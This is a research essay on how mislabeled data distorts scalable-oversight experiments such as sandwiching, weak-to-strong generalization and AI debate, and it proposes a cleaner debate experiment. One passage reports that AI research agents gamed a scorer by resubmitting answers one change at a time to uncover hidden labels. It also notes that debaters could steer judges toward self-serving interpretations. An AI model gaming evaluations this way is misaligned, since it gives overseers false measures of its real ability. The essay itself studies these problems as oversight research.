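A high gap recovered does not show that people can tell when the model is wrong. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the 2022 data and finds that participants were less likely to answer an MMLU question correctly if they exchanged more than one message with the model. The same pattern appeared in a replication, but not on QuALITY. One explanation is that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This strategy would raise their score without any skill at checking the model,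 and it would stop working once the model knew everything they did. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern does not prove people used this strategy.

The same paper reports a new experiment in which 192 people each answered four two-option questions about law, medicine or Lojban. The researchers chose questions on which the model was right 75% of the time. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model. If the ceiling is a perfect score, they recovered about 36% of the gap between their unaided score and the ceiling, but copying the model's answers would have recovered 44%. Researchers should therefore report the model's own score alongside the gap recovered.

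People can do better than copying the model's answers only where the model is wrong and they are right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used answers from over 420 people and GPT-5-mini, and found such cases on only 8.9% of the questions. Choosing between the human and AI answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%.

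Label error matters more for a share this small. Suppose 8% of the labels are wrong, the model gives the true answer on 70% of those questions, and people choose the wrongly marked answer on half of them. Questions that meet all three conditions would make up 2.8% of the total, or nearly a third of the cases in which people seemed to know better than the model. The researchers also tested forms of assistance on the questions where the model was least confident. That set may have had a higher proportion of faulty questions, since bad wording can make a model unsure.

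### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a weak AI model to study whether a strong model can learn more than its supervisor knows. They trained a small model on a dataset's labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on the small model's labels. They trained another copy of the large model on the dataset's own labels to set the ceiling. The gap recovered measures how close the weakly supervised large model came to that ceiling.

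With a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that rewarded the large model for trusting its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. On the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, large models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap without such additions.

All three models are scored against the same test labels, so label errors unrelated to the models' own errors cancel out of the gap recovered. But the ceiling model can learn the labelers' predictable mistakes during training and then gain points for repeating them on the test. Suppose the weak, weakly supervised and ceiling models are right on 60%, 80% and 90% of soundly labeled two-option questions. The weakly supervised model then recovers 67% of the gap between the other two. If 10% of the test labels are wrong, and the ceiling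 model matches 60% of those wrong labels while the other two models' errors are unrelated to them, the measured figure falls to 55%. This could explain part of the poor result on chatbot preferences, where people often disagree, although weak supervision may also work less well there.

Later papers, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), still use the measure. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains to differences in what the supervisor and the student know. A student that is right 60% of the time can therefore learn from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and reach 75%.

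A model trained on human labels is not always a ceiling. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), models trained on a weak model's labels, weighted by its confidence, averaged 56.6% on questions from four online forums, while models trained on the human labels averaged 53.9%. When a method outscores its ceiling like this, the gap recovered exceeds 100%. Another AI model did the scoring, so the difference may partly reflect that model's biases.

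In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. One of their best ideas improved a production model's score by only 0.5 points, which could be chance.

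The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden labels. This method recovers wrong labels as easily as right ones. The researchers recommend testing the agents' ideas on new datasets, but an idea that raised scores by predicting labelers' mistakes would still do so on a new dataset whose labelers made the same kinds of mistakes.

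### Judges who know more than the experts

Like soft labels, fixed labels from experts penalise a judge for knowing more than the experts. Suppose experts' labels are 92% accurate.

| How the judge answers | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the experts on every question | 92% | 100% |
| Corrects half of the experts' mistakes | 96% | 96% |
| Is always right | 100% | 92% |

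Each expert mistake that the judge corrects lowers the judge's measured score. If unaided non-experts score 60% and the experts' own answers are the labels, a perfect judge appears to recover only 80% of the gap between non-experts and experts. Researchers who choose the highest-scoring oversight method would therefore choose the one that best imitates experts.

Label error becomes a problem well before a judge is perfect, but a score far below the label accuracy usually has other causes. *TamilEOT* (2026) describes a dataset for detecting when someone speaking Tamil on the telephone has finished their turn. It estimates that 97.1% of the labels are right and warns that a score much above this would mean agreeing with labeling errors. The best model scored 86.13%, so the paper concludes that label quality was not yet limiting the model's score. The 97.1% estimate relied on one listener's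 verdicts on 197 clips. Three of those verdicts were wrong, which the team discovered because all seven labelers had disagreed with the listener.

Models trained on expert labels may not copy every mistake in them. Burns and colleagues found that larger models copied fewer of their weak supervisors' errors than smaller models did. But they warn that human errors may be easier to imitate than a weak model's, because future models will probably have learned a lot about human behavior.

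### What experts can still contribute

Experts can sometimes show that a model is more accurate than they are. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) derive limits on accuracy from agreement alone. If experts tend to be right on the same questions, the chance that two of them agree is at least the product of their accuracies. Two equally accurate experts who agree on 81% of questions can therefore be right on at most 90%, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

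The other limit is on the model's true accuracy. If the model is more likely to give the true answer than any particular wrong one when the experts' pooled label is wrong, its true accuracy must be at least as high as its agreement with the labels. In this example, a model that agrees with the pooled labels on 93% of questions would be more accurate than the average expert.

Proving this takes many questions. With 500, allowing for chance at the 95% level lowers the model's minimum accuracy to about 87.5% and raises the experts' maximum accuracy to 93%, so the model may not be more accurate. With 10,000, the limits are about 91.8% and 90.7%, which is enough to show that the model is more accurate. The argument also fails if the model has learned the experts' mistakes. In the earlier example, a model that copied every label would be right only 92% of the time.

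Experts can also mark a model's answers as right or wrong, and researchers can correct for the experts' known error rates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies this correction, which researchers can also use in a label audit. If experts accept 95% of right answers, 20% of wrong ones and 93.5% of the model's answers overall, the model's accuracy is (0.935 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 98%, so experts can measure a model that makes fewer mistakes than they do.

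The formula is sensitive to small errors in the estimated rates. If experts accept 95% of right answers but researchers estimate 93%, the formula gives an impossible accuracy of just over 100%. Experts may also make more errors on the model's own answers than on the test questions, particularly if the model is persuasive.

Experts who see the model's answer first may simply approve it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compares labels that people chose alone with those they chose after seeing GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when scored against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The task was subjective, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements, but researchers can't tell how many from these scores. This is another reason to have experts answer first. They could then explain any changes they make after seeing the model's answer.

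Specialists may also still be able to rule out wrong answers, as *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes.

### Recent studies with live experts

Few recent studies have brought experts back into the experiment. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports one such study, a medical trial that resembles sandwiching. General cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist worked alone and another used AMIE, an experimental medical AI system from Google. A specialist in inherited heart disease then compared the two assessments without knowing which had involved AI.

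The specialists preferred the AI-assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and called the rest ties. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. They did not write their own assessments, so the trial has no expert ceiling from which to calculate the gap recovered.

Three specialists took part, but only one judged each pair, so the trial could not measure how often they would have disagreed. If the specialists noticed 80% of real errors and wrongly reported an error in 10% of sound assessments, the true difference in error rates would be 16 points instead of the measured 11.2. This assumes they were equally accurate on both kinds of assessment. In their comments, they often praised the assisted assessments for being more comprehensive. If that thoroughness made them overlook mistakes, the true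 difference could be smaller. Having a second specialist judge even 30 of the pairs would have given a first estimate of disagreement.

The trial also had genetic test results for 77 of the patients. These results did not depend on the specialists' opinions, and neither the general cardiologists nor AMIE saw them. Researchers could use such results to check answers about whether a patient's disease was inherited, although a negative test does not rule out an inherited cause.

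*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* replaces most of the people in its sandwiching experiment with AI models. One model plays a non-expert who wants a website, and another judges whether the resulting plan meets a list of requirements. AI models wrote the target plans from real websites, and the experiment treats each plan as what the user truly wants. This settles the goal, but experts can still disagree about whether a design meets it. Human judges gave finished websites from the baseline method an average score of 0.453, compared with 0.338 from the AI judge. The human judges scored only websites that ran successfully, which may account for part of the difference. Measuring how much comes from judgement would require two or more people to score the same websites as the AI, against the same requirements.

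## How label error affects debate results

A wrong label distorts the final score in a sandwiching experiment. In a debate with assigned sides, it also affects the debate itself, because the experimenters use the label to assign each debater an answer to defend.

### When the marked answer is wrong

Most debate experiments reduce a multiple-choice question to two options, the labeled answer and one of the others, called the distractor. Suppose a question has options A to D, the label is A, and the true answer is B. If the experimenters choose B as the distractor, the debater assigned to be honest defends a false answer and the opponent defends the true one, so a judge who picks the true answer is marked wrong. If they choose C or D, both debaters defend false answers, and the judge is marked right for picking A even though it is false.

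Kenton and colleagues paired each answer labelled correct with a random one of the other options. If a four-option question is mislabelled and the true answer is one of the other three, a random choice leaves it out two-thirds of the time. Michael and colleagues used the option labelled wrong that QuALITY's untimed readers had most often called the best distractor. Readers who doubted a label probably named the true answer, so swapped roles, in which the debater assigned the "wrong" answer defends the true one, may be more common in Michael and colleagues' debates.

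When roles are swapped, the judge matches the label only by choosing the wrong answer, so label error hides part of debate's benefit. When both answers are false, the result depends on which one is easier to defend. That may often be the answer labeled correct, since the question's writer had some reason for choosing it.

A judge who sees only the transcript may be unable to tell that something is wrong. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes part of a debate about why a family in a science fiction story is travelling together. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character's plan to build a community and have many children. The other says they hope to make money, and quotes a grandfather who has already made a hundred million dollars. The first quotation doesn't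 mention a mission, and the second is about a fortune the family already has. A judge with only these quotations could reasonably doubt both answers but would have to choose one.

### Guessing what the question's writer had in mind

In the original debate proposal, judges vote against any debater they catch lying. Michael and colleagues relaxed this rule because honest debaters also make mistakes. Instead, they asked judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked correct, and explained to everyone how the questions had been written. They also revealed the marked answer after each debate and ranked the judges on a leaderboard, so judges could learn what kinds of answers writers tend to mark.

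On a sound question, predicting which answer the writer marked correct and finding the truth lead to the same answer. One debate asked why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold weapons to Cuban agents. The first debater said Pashkov wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the second said he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The second debater could quote Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favoured any disturbance near the United States, and the judge initially gave this answer a 70% chance. The first debater then showed that Pashkov had planted an invoice to incriminate the Cubans. The judge called this "the end twist" and finished 99% sure of the scapegoat answer, which the writer had marked correct.

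Nothing suggests that this label was wrong. But asking which answer fits a twist is also a good way to guess what a question's writer would test, and it could lead a judge to a wrong label.

That skill has no value outside the experiment. When someone asks an AI system a vague question, the right answer depends on what that person wants to know. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters could find this out from a user profile or by asking the judge before committing to an answer. They also warn that a debater could persuade the judge to accept an interpretation of the question that works against the judge's interests.

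The two best judges may have been good at predicting which answer the question writers had marked correct, even on some faulty questions. They were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. If each verdict had a 7.5% chance of being marked wrong because of a faulty question, a perfect score would happen only about 6% of the time. Such luck is less surprising because these two were picked out afterwards for their high scores.

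### What the first successful human debates show

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and had them take turns as debaters and judges. Judges chose the answer marked correct in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that, because some questions were faulty, even an ideal judge would choose that answer at most about 92.5% of the time.

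If 7.5% of the labels are faulty, the true gain is between (10 − 7.5)/0.925 and (10 + 7.5)/0.925, or about 3 to 19 points, by the bounds derived earlier. Debate would then beat consultancy in these sessions no matter how the judges answered the questions with faulty labels.

However, an ideal judge would miss the marked answer in 7.5% of verdicts, and the share of faulty questions is probably higher. The debaters doubted the marked answer 13% of the time, including 10% where it was merely arguable, and an ideal judge would still match it in about half of those arguable cases. If 13% of questions are faulty, the true gain lies between −3 and 26 points, so debate is no longer certain to be better. Still, faulty questions are very unlikely to account for the whole 10-point gain, because judges would have to match the marked answer on them 77 percentage points more often in debates than in consultancies.

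Chance is at least as serious a problem. With so few sessions, the gain has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, and the difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, so the two conditions had different mixes of questions and people. The difference was still barely significant after they adjusted for who was judging.

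Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of every wrong verdict. They tagged a bad question, meaning one with a false premise or a plainly wrong answer, in 13% of the wrong verdicts in debates and 4% of those in consultancies. These percentages fit three of 24 wrong verdicts in debates and one of 25 in consultancies. If those four bad questions were spread at random among the 49 wrong verdicts, at least three would be in debates about 29% of the time.

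The counts also leave out bad questions on which the judge chose the answer marked correct, because the researchers tagged only judges' errors. The debaters' ratings suggest that about five of the 154 debates had a wrong label. If the three tagged sessions were among them, judges chose the wrongly labeled answer in the other two. The counts give no sign that debate won by leading judges to wrong labels, but they are far too small to estimate how often this happened.

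Faulty questions may also have made the judges look overconfident. When judges in human debates were at least 95% sure, their answers matched the label only 88% of the time. Suppose such judges are right on 97% of sound questions. If 10% of their questions are arguable and 3% have swapped labels, they would match the label on 0.87 × 97% + 0.10 × 50% + 0.03 × 3%, or about 89%. Faulty questions could explain most of the shortfall, unless judges were rarely this confident about arguable questions.

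### Larger and smaller gains on the same stories

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used debates between language models on more strictly filtered QuALITY questions. Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided. Language model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%.

For the human judges, the gain over consultancy is again 10 points, so a label error rate of 7.5% gives the same range of 3 to 19. The stricter filter probably left fewer faulty questions, which would narrow the range. The model judges' 22-point gain is harder to attribute to label error. It would still be at least 16 points if 7.5% of the questions had faulty labels and the judges' answers to those questions favoured debate as much as possible.

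Arnesen and colleagues report a much smaller effect. Training a language model to win debates against copies of itself raised judge accuracy on QuALITY-HARD by 4 points. The gain is statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁶), but that test treats the labels as correct. With 7.5% of the labels faulty, the true gain could be from −4 to 12 points. Faulty labels could account for the whole gain only if training raised the judge's rate of agreement with them by about 53 percentage points.

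The debaters were rewarded according to the judge's confidence, so training gave them no direct reason to defend faulty labels. But the judge was a model trained on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments, including verdicts from people whom Michael and colleagues had asked to predict the marked answer. The judge could have learned to predict the marked answer too, and the debaters could then have learned to exploit that.

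### Debates in which nothing is hidden

In the QuALITY experiments, the judge can't see the story. Kenton and colleagues also tested debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. They used nine tasks, with 128 questions from each and labels from existing datasets. Debate beat direct answering on tasks where the judge couldn't see the article. On the other tasks, debate gave little or no advantage to judges that were weaker than the debaters but not too weak.

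Label error can't easily hide a large benefit from debate. If the measured gain is zero and 7.5% of the labels are faulty, the true gain is at most about 8 points. For label error to hide even a 5-point gain, debate would have to lower the judge's rate of agreement with the faulty labels by 62 percentage points. If the faulty labels are swapped and debate helps equally on all questions, a measured gain of zero means the true gain is also zero.

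Label errors can obscure small gains from debate. In a sample of 128 questions, a label error rate of 8% means about ten questions have faulty labels. If judges matched the label on two fewer of those questions in debates than when answering directly, debate's measured gain would fall by 1.6 percentage points.

Wrong labels can do more damage when debaters choose their own side. Kenton and colleagues found that in open consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or a wrong one. Suppose a consultant chooses the true answer to 90% of two-option questions and 5% of the labels are swapped. The labels would mark 14% of the consultant's choices as wrong, and about a third of those would be true. A judge who accepted those true answers would appear to have been misled. Debate reduced the judges' acceptance of choices marked wrong, but with strong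 consultants, researchers need very accurate labels to know how much of that reduction is an improvement.

Elasky and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. One model proposes a solution, an equally strong critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. Debate beat open consultancy for three of five pairs of debater and judge, by 14 to 16 points on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions. For the other two pairs, the experiment would probably have detected a gain larger than 3 to 5 points but found none.

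Some of these gains depend on the scoring method. A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added maths problems and reported gains for five of eight combinations of model pair and subject. A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject solutions about equally often, which could make debate look better even if every judge were guessing. The researchers calculated that this would explain only about 1 point of a 14-point gain on programming. They also reported plain accuracy, which rose by about 11 points for both pairs on the puzzles and 7.6 points for the successful pair on programming, but only 2.5 and 5.0 points for the two successful pairs on maths.

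The puzzles have exact solutions, so the gains on them are strong evidence that debate can help even when the labels are correct. The maths gains are weaker evidence, because a remaining label error rate of 5% could in principle account for either of them, even after the researchers had corrected one maths dataset and rejected another for wrong labels.

### When faulty tests count against debate

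Three months before their positive results, Elasky and Nakasako had reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, equally well in four, and better in one. The worst result came from BigCodeBench, the programming benchmark whose broken tests they later repaired. After debates in which two models each proposed and defended a solution, judges accepted 90% of the solutions that failed the tests. They accepted 39% after consultancy and 30% when they saw only the solutions.

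Elasky and Nakasako first blamed credulous judges, who might assume that one of two confident debaters must be right. Elasky and colleagues later blamed the benchmark instead. According to one task's description, a series of dates should include both the start and the end of a range. The range from 1 to 10 January should therefore give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten dates, and the judge accepted both programs, which counted as two judge errors.

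A few such tasks can greatly affect this measure. Both solutions passed the tests in 82% of the rounds between the stronger models. If faulty tests rejected correct programs in 6% of these rounds, they would account for a third of the 18% with a failure.

AI models later reviewed all 1,140 tasks and flagged at least one problem in 646 of them, or 57%. The most common problem was a description with more than one reasonable reading. The review started from debate transcripts, so it may have been especially good at finding the faults that debates expose. But it also flagged nine of ten faults that other users had reported publicly.

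Elasky and colleagues argue that faulty tests harm debate more than consultancy, because only debate rewards a critic for pointing out that a sound program will fail the tests. This argument is incomplete, because if the judge believes the critic, the verdict matches the label and debate's score rises. Faulty tests lower the score only if the judge accepts the defence of the sound program, as in the example with the dates.

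Faulty tests in BigCodeBench can't explain all of the negative results. In the earlier study, debate also did worse than consultancy on ARC-AGI puzzles, with 72.6% accuracy against 78.0% in one comparison. Those puzzles have exact answers, so weak judges probably contributed too. The two accounts name different versions of BigCodeBench, so it is unclear how many faults remained during the debates. Rerunning the original debates on the repaired tasks would show how much the tests contributed.

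### Statements that the researchers wrote themselves

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested 507 people on science and technology. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten topics such as quantum computers and black holes. They took the true statements from reliable sources and invented plausible false ones, but no specialist checked the pairs.

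People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate, because the debate readers started below the 50% expected from guessing. If they had ignored the debate and guessed at random, their expected accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points.

Two other groups also read a debate and answered individually before discussing it. Based on the reported percentages, the three groups together gave 157 correct answers out of 324 (48%) before the debates and 190 (59%) afterwards. This 10-point gain is a better estimate because it comes from more people and they started close to 50%.

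At least one of the pairs is open to dispute. The statement marked true is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that this constrained an existing market. But the ban covered only flights over land and began in 1973, before Concorde entered passenger service in 1976. The statement marked false is that the United States paid for exploratory research into supersonic airliners but later decided they were not viable. The government did fund development of such an airliner, until Congress ended the programme in 1971. A judge who knew this history could reasonably choose the statement marked false.

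One doubtful pair among the published examples is weak evidence about the other 90. A rough check comes from the AI judge Gemini 3 Flash, which chose the statement marked true 96% of the time after reading the debates. If it could only guess on faulty pairs, at most about 8% of the pairs were faulty. With 8% faulty, the 10-point gain in human accuracy would correspond to a true gain of between 2 and 20 points. But the model may have recognised which statements the researchers meant to be true, in which case more than 8% of the pairs could be faulty.

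*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) studied claims on which people often have firm opinions. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, the study used claims about COVID-19 and climate change that reliable sources could verify, and compared judges with mainstream and sceptical beliefs. Human judges gained less from debate than the 507 people did, but the judges were more accurate to begin with.

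Specialists can mostly agree about a claim that the public disputes, so these labels may be more reliable than the word "controversial" suggests. But the evidence on COVID-19 claims changed during the pandemic, so a label could have been right when a source was published and wrong a year later. Each claim therefore needs a date.

### Whether label error explains the mixed results

The table shows how far label error could change the main results if 7.5% of the labels were faulty in every study. The ranges cover every possible pattern of answers to the faulty questions but do not account for random variation.

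| Study and judges | Source of the labels | Debate compared with | Measured gain in points | Possible true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | QuALITY readers | Consultancy | 10 | 3 to 19 |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, people | QuALITY readers, stricter filter | Consultancy | 10 | 3 to 19 |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, AI models | QuALITY readers, stricter filter | Consultancy | 22 | 16 to 32 |
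| Arnesen and colleagues, AI model | QuALITY readers | Debaters before training | 4 | −4 to 12 |
| Kenton and colleagues, AI models, nothing hidden | Existing datasets | Direct answering | About 0 | −8 to 8 |
| Elasky and colleagues, AI models, puzzles | Exact solutions | Open consultancy | 11 | 4 to 20 |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, people | Statements by the researchers | Before the debate | 10 | 3 to 19 |

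Label error could explain some of the differences between these studies, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. The best evidence is that experiments using the same source of labels still got different results. In the programming experiments by Elasky and colleagues, on nearly the same problems, one pair of models gained 7.6 points in accuracy and two others gained about 1. When Michael and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a debater on QuALITY questions, judges scored 78% with its debates and 80% with its consultancies, although debate had helped when the debaters were human.

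Hidden information explains more of the pattern. Debate has usually helped when the judge could not read the source, perhaps because debaters find the relevant passages. But Michael and colleagues found that judges did worse with consultants than with debaters, even though consultants revealed more of the story (5.8%, compared with 3.5% for pairs of debaters). An opponent must therefore do more than supply quotations. The gains on puzzles and programming also show that debate can help when nothing is hidden.

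The critic's skill may explain those gains. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. When they replaced the judge in one pair with a model as strong as the critic, debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The solutions, arguments and tests stayed the same, so label error can't easily explain the change. This evidence is limited because it comes from only five pairs of models.

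Weak baselines make some of debate's gains look larger. Arnesen and colleagues tried "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither side sees the other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so much of debate's apparent advantage on those questions came from showing the judge both sides. Debate's gain over ordinary consultancy is therefore a poor measure of the value of rebuttal.

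### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an abandoned experiment that would be a good starting point. In it, people who can't program judge which of two outputs a function will produce. The labels are exact, the judges lack a skill that the debaters have, and newer models may argue better for wrong answers than the models in the pilots did.

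Researchers could give 600 such questions to judges under debate, double consultancy and direct answering, with different people judging each question in each condition. On 200 questions, the researchers would mark a wrong output as correct, choosing one that programmers often give by mistake. In half of these, the other option would be the true output, and in the rest it would be another wrong one. The debaters and judges would not know which questions were faulty. The researchers would not reveal the marked answers until the end.

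The 400 questions with sound labels would show whether debate helps. The 200 with faulty labels would show whether debate leads judges to wrong labels more or less often than the other methods, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. In a dataset with 8% of its labels faulty, an error of that size would change a measured gain by less than one percentage point.

The researchers could also vary the other suspected causes. For a random half of the questions, the judge would see only the lines of code that the debaters quote, and for a separate random half, weaker models would argue. If debate's advantage appears only when the code is hidden, hidden information is the likely reason. If it appears only with the stronger debaters, their skill matters more. If it disappears when debate is compared with double consultancy, earlier baselines were too weak. If none of these changes has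 much effect but debate matches the faulty labels much more or much less often than the other methods do, label error becomes a more plausible explanation for the conflicting results.

Planted errors may still differ from those question writers make. To check this, the researchers could have new readers relabel the questions from the QuALITY debates without seeing the transcripts or the original labels. The readers should be able to answer "neither" or "both", since a forced choice would hide the questions on which no debater could have been right.
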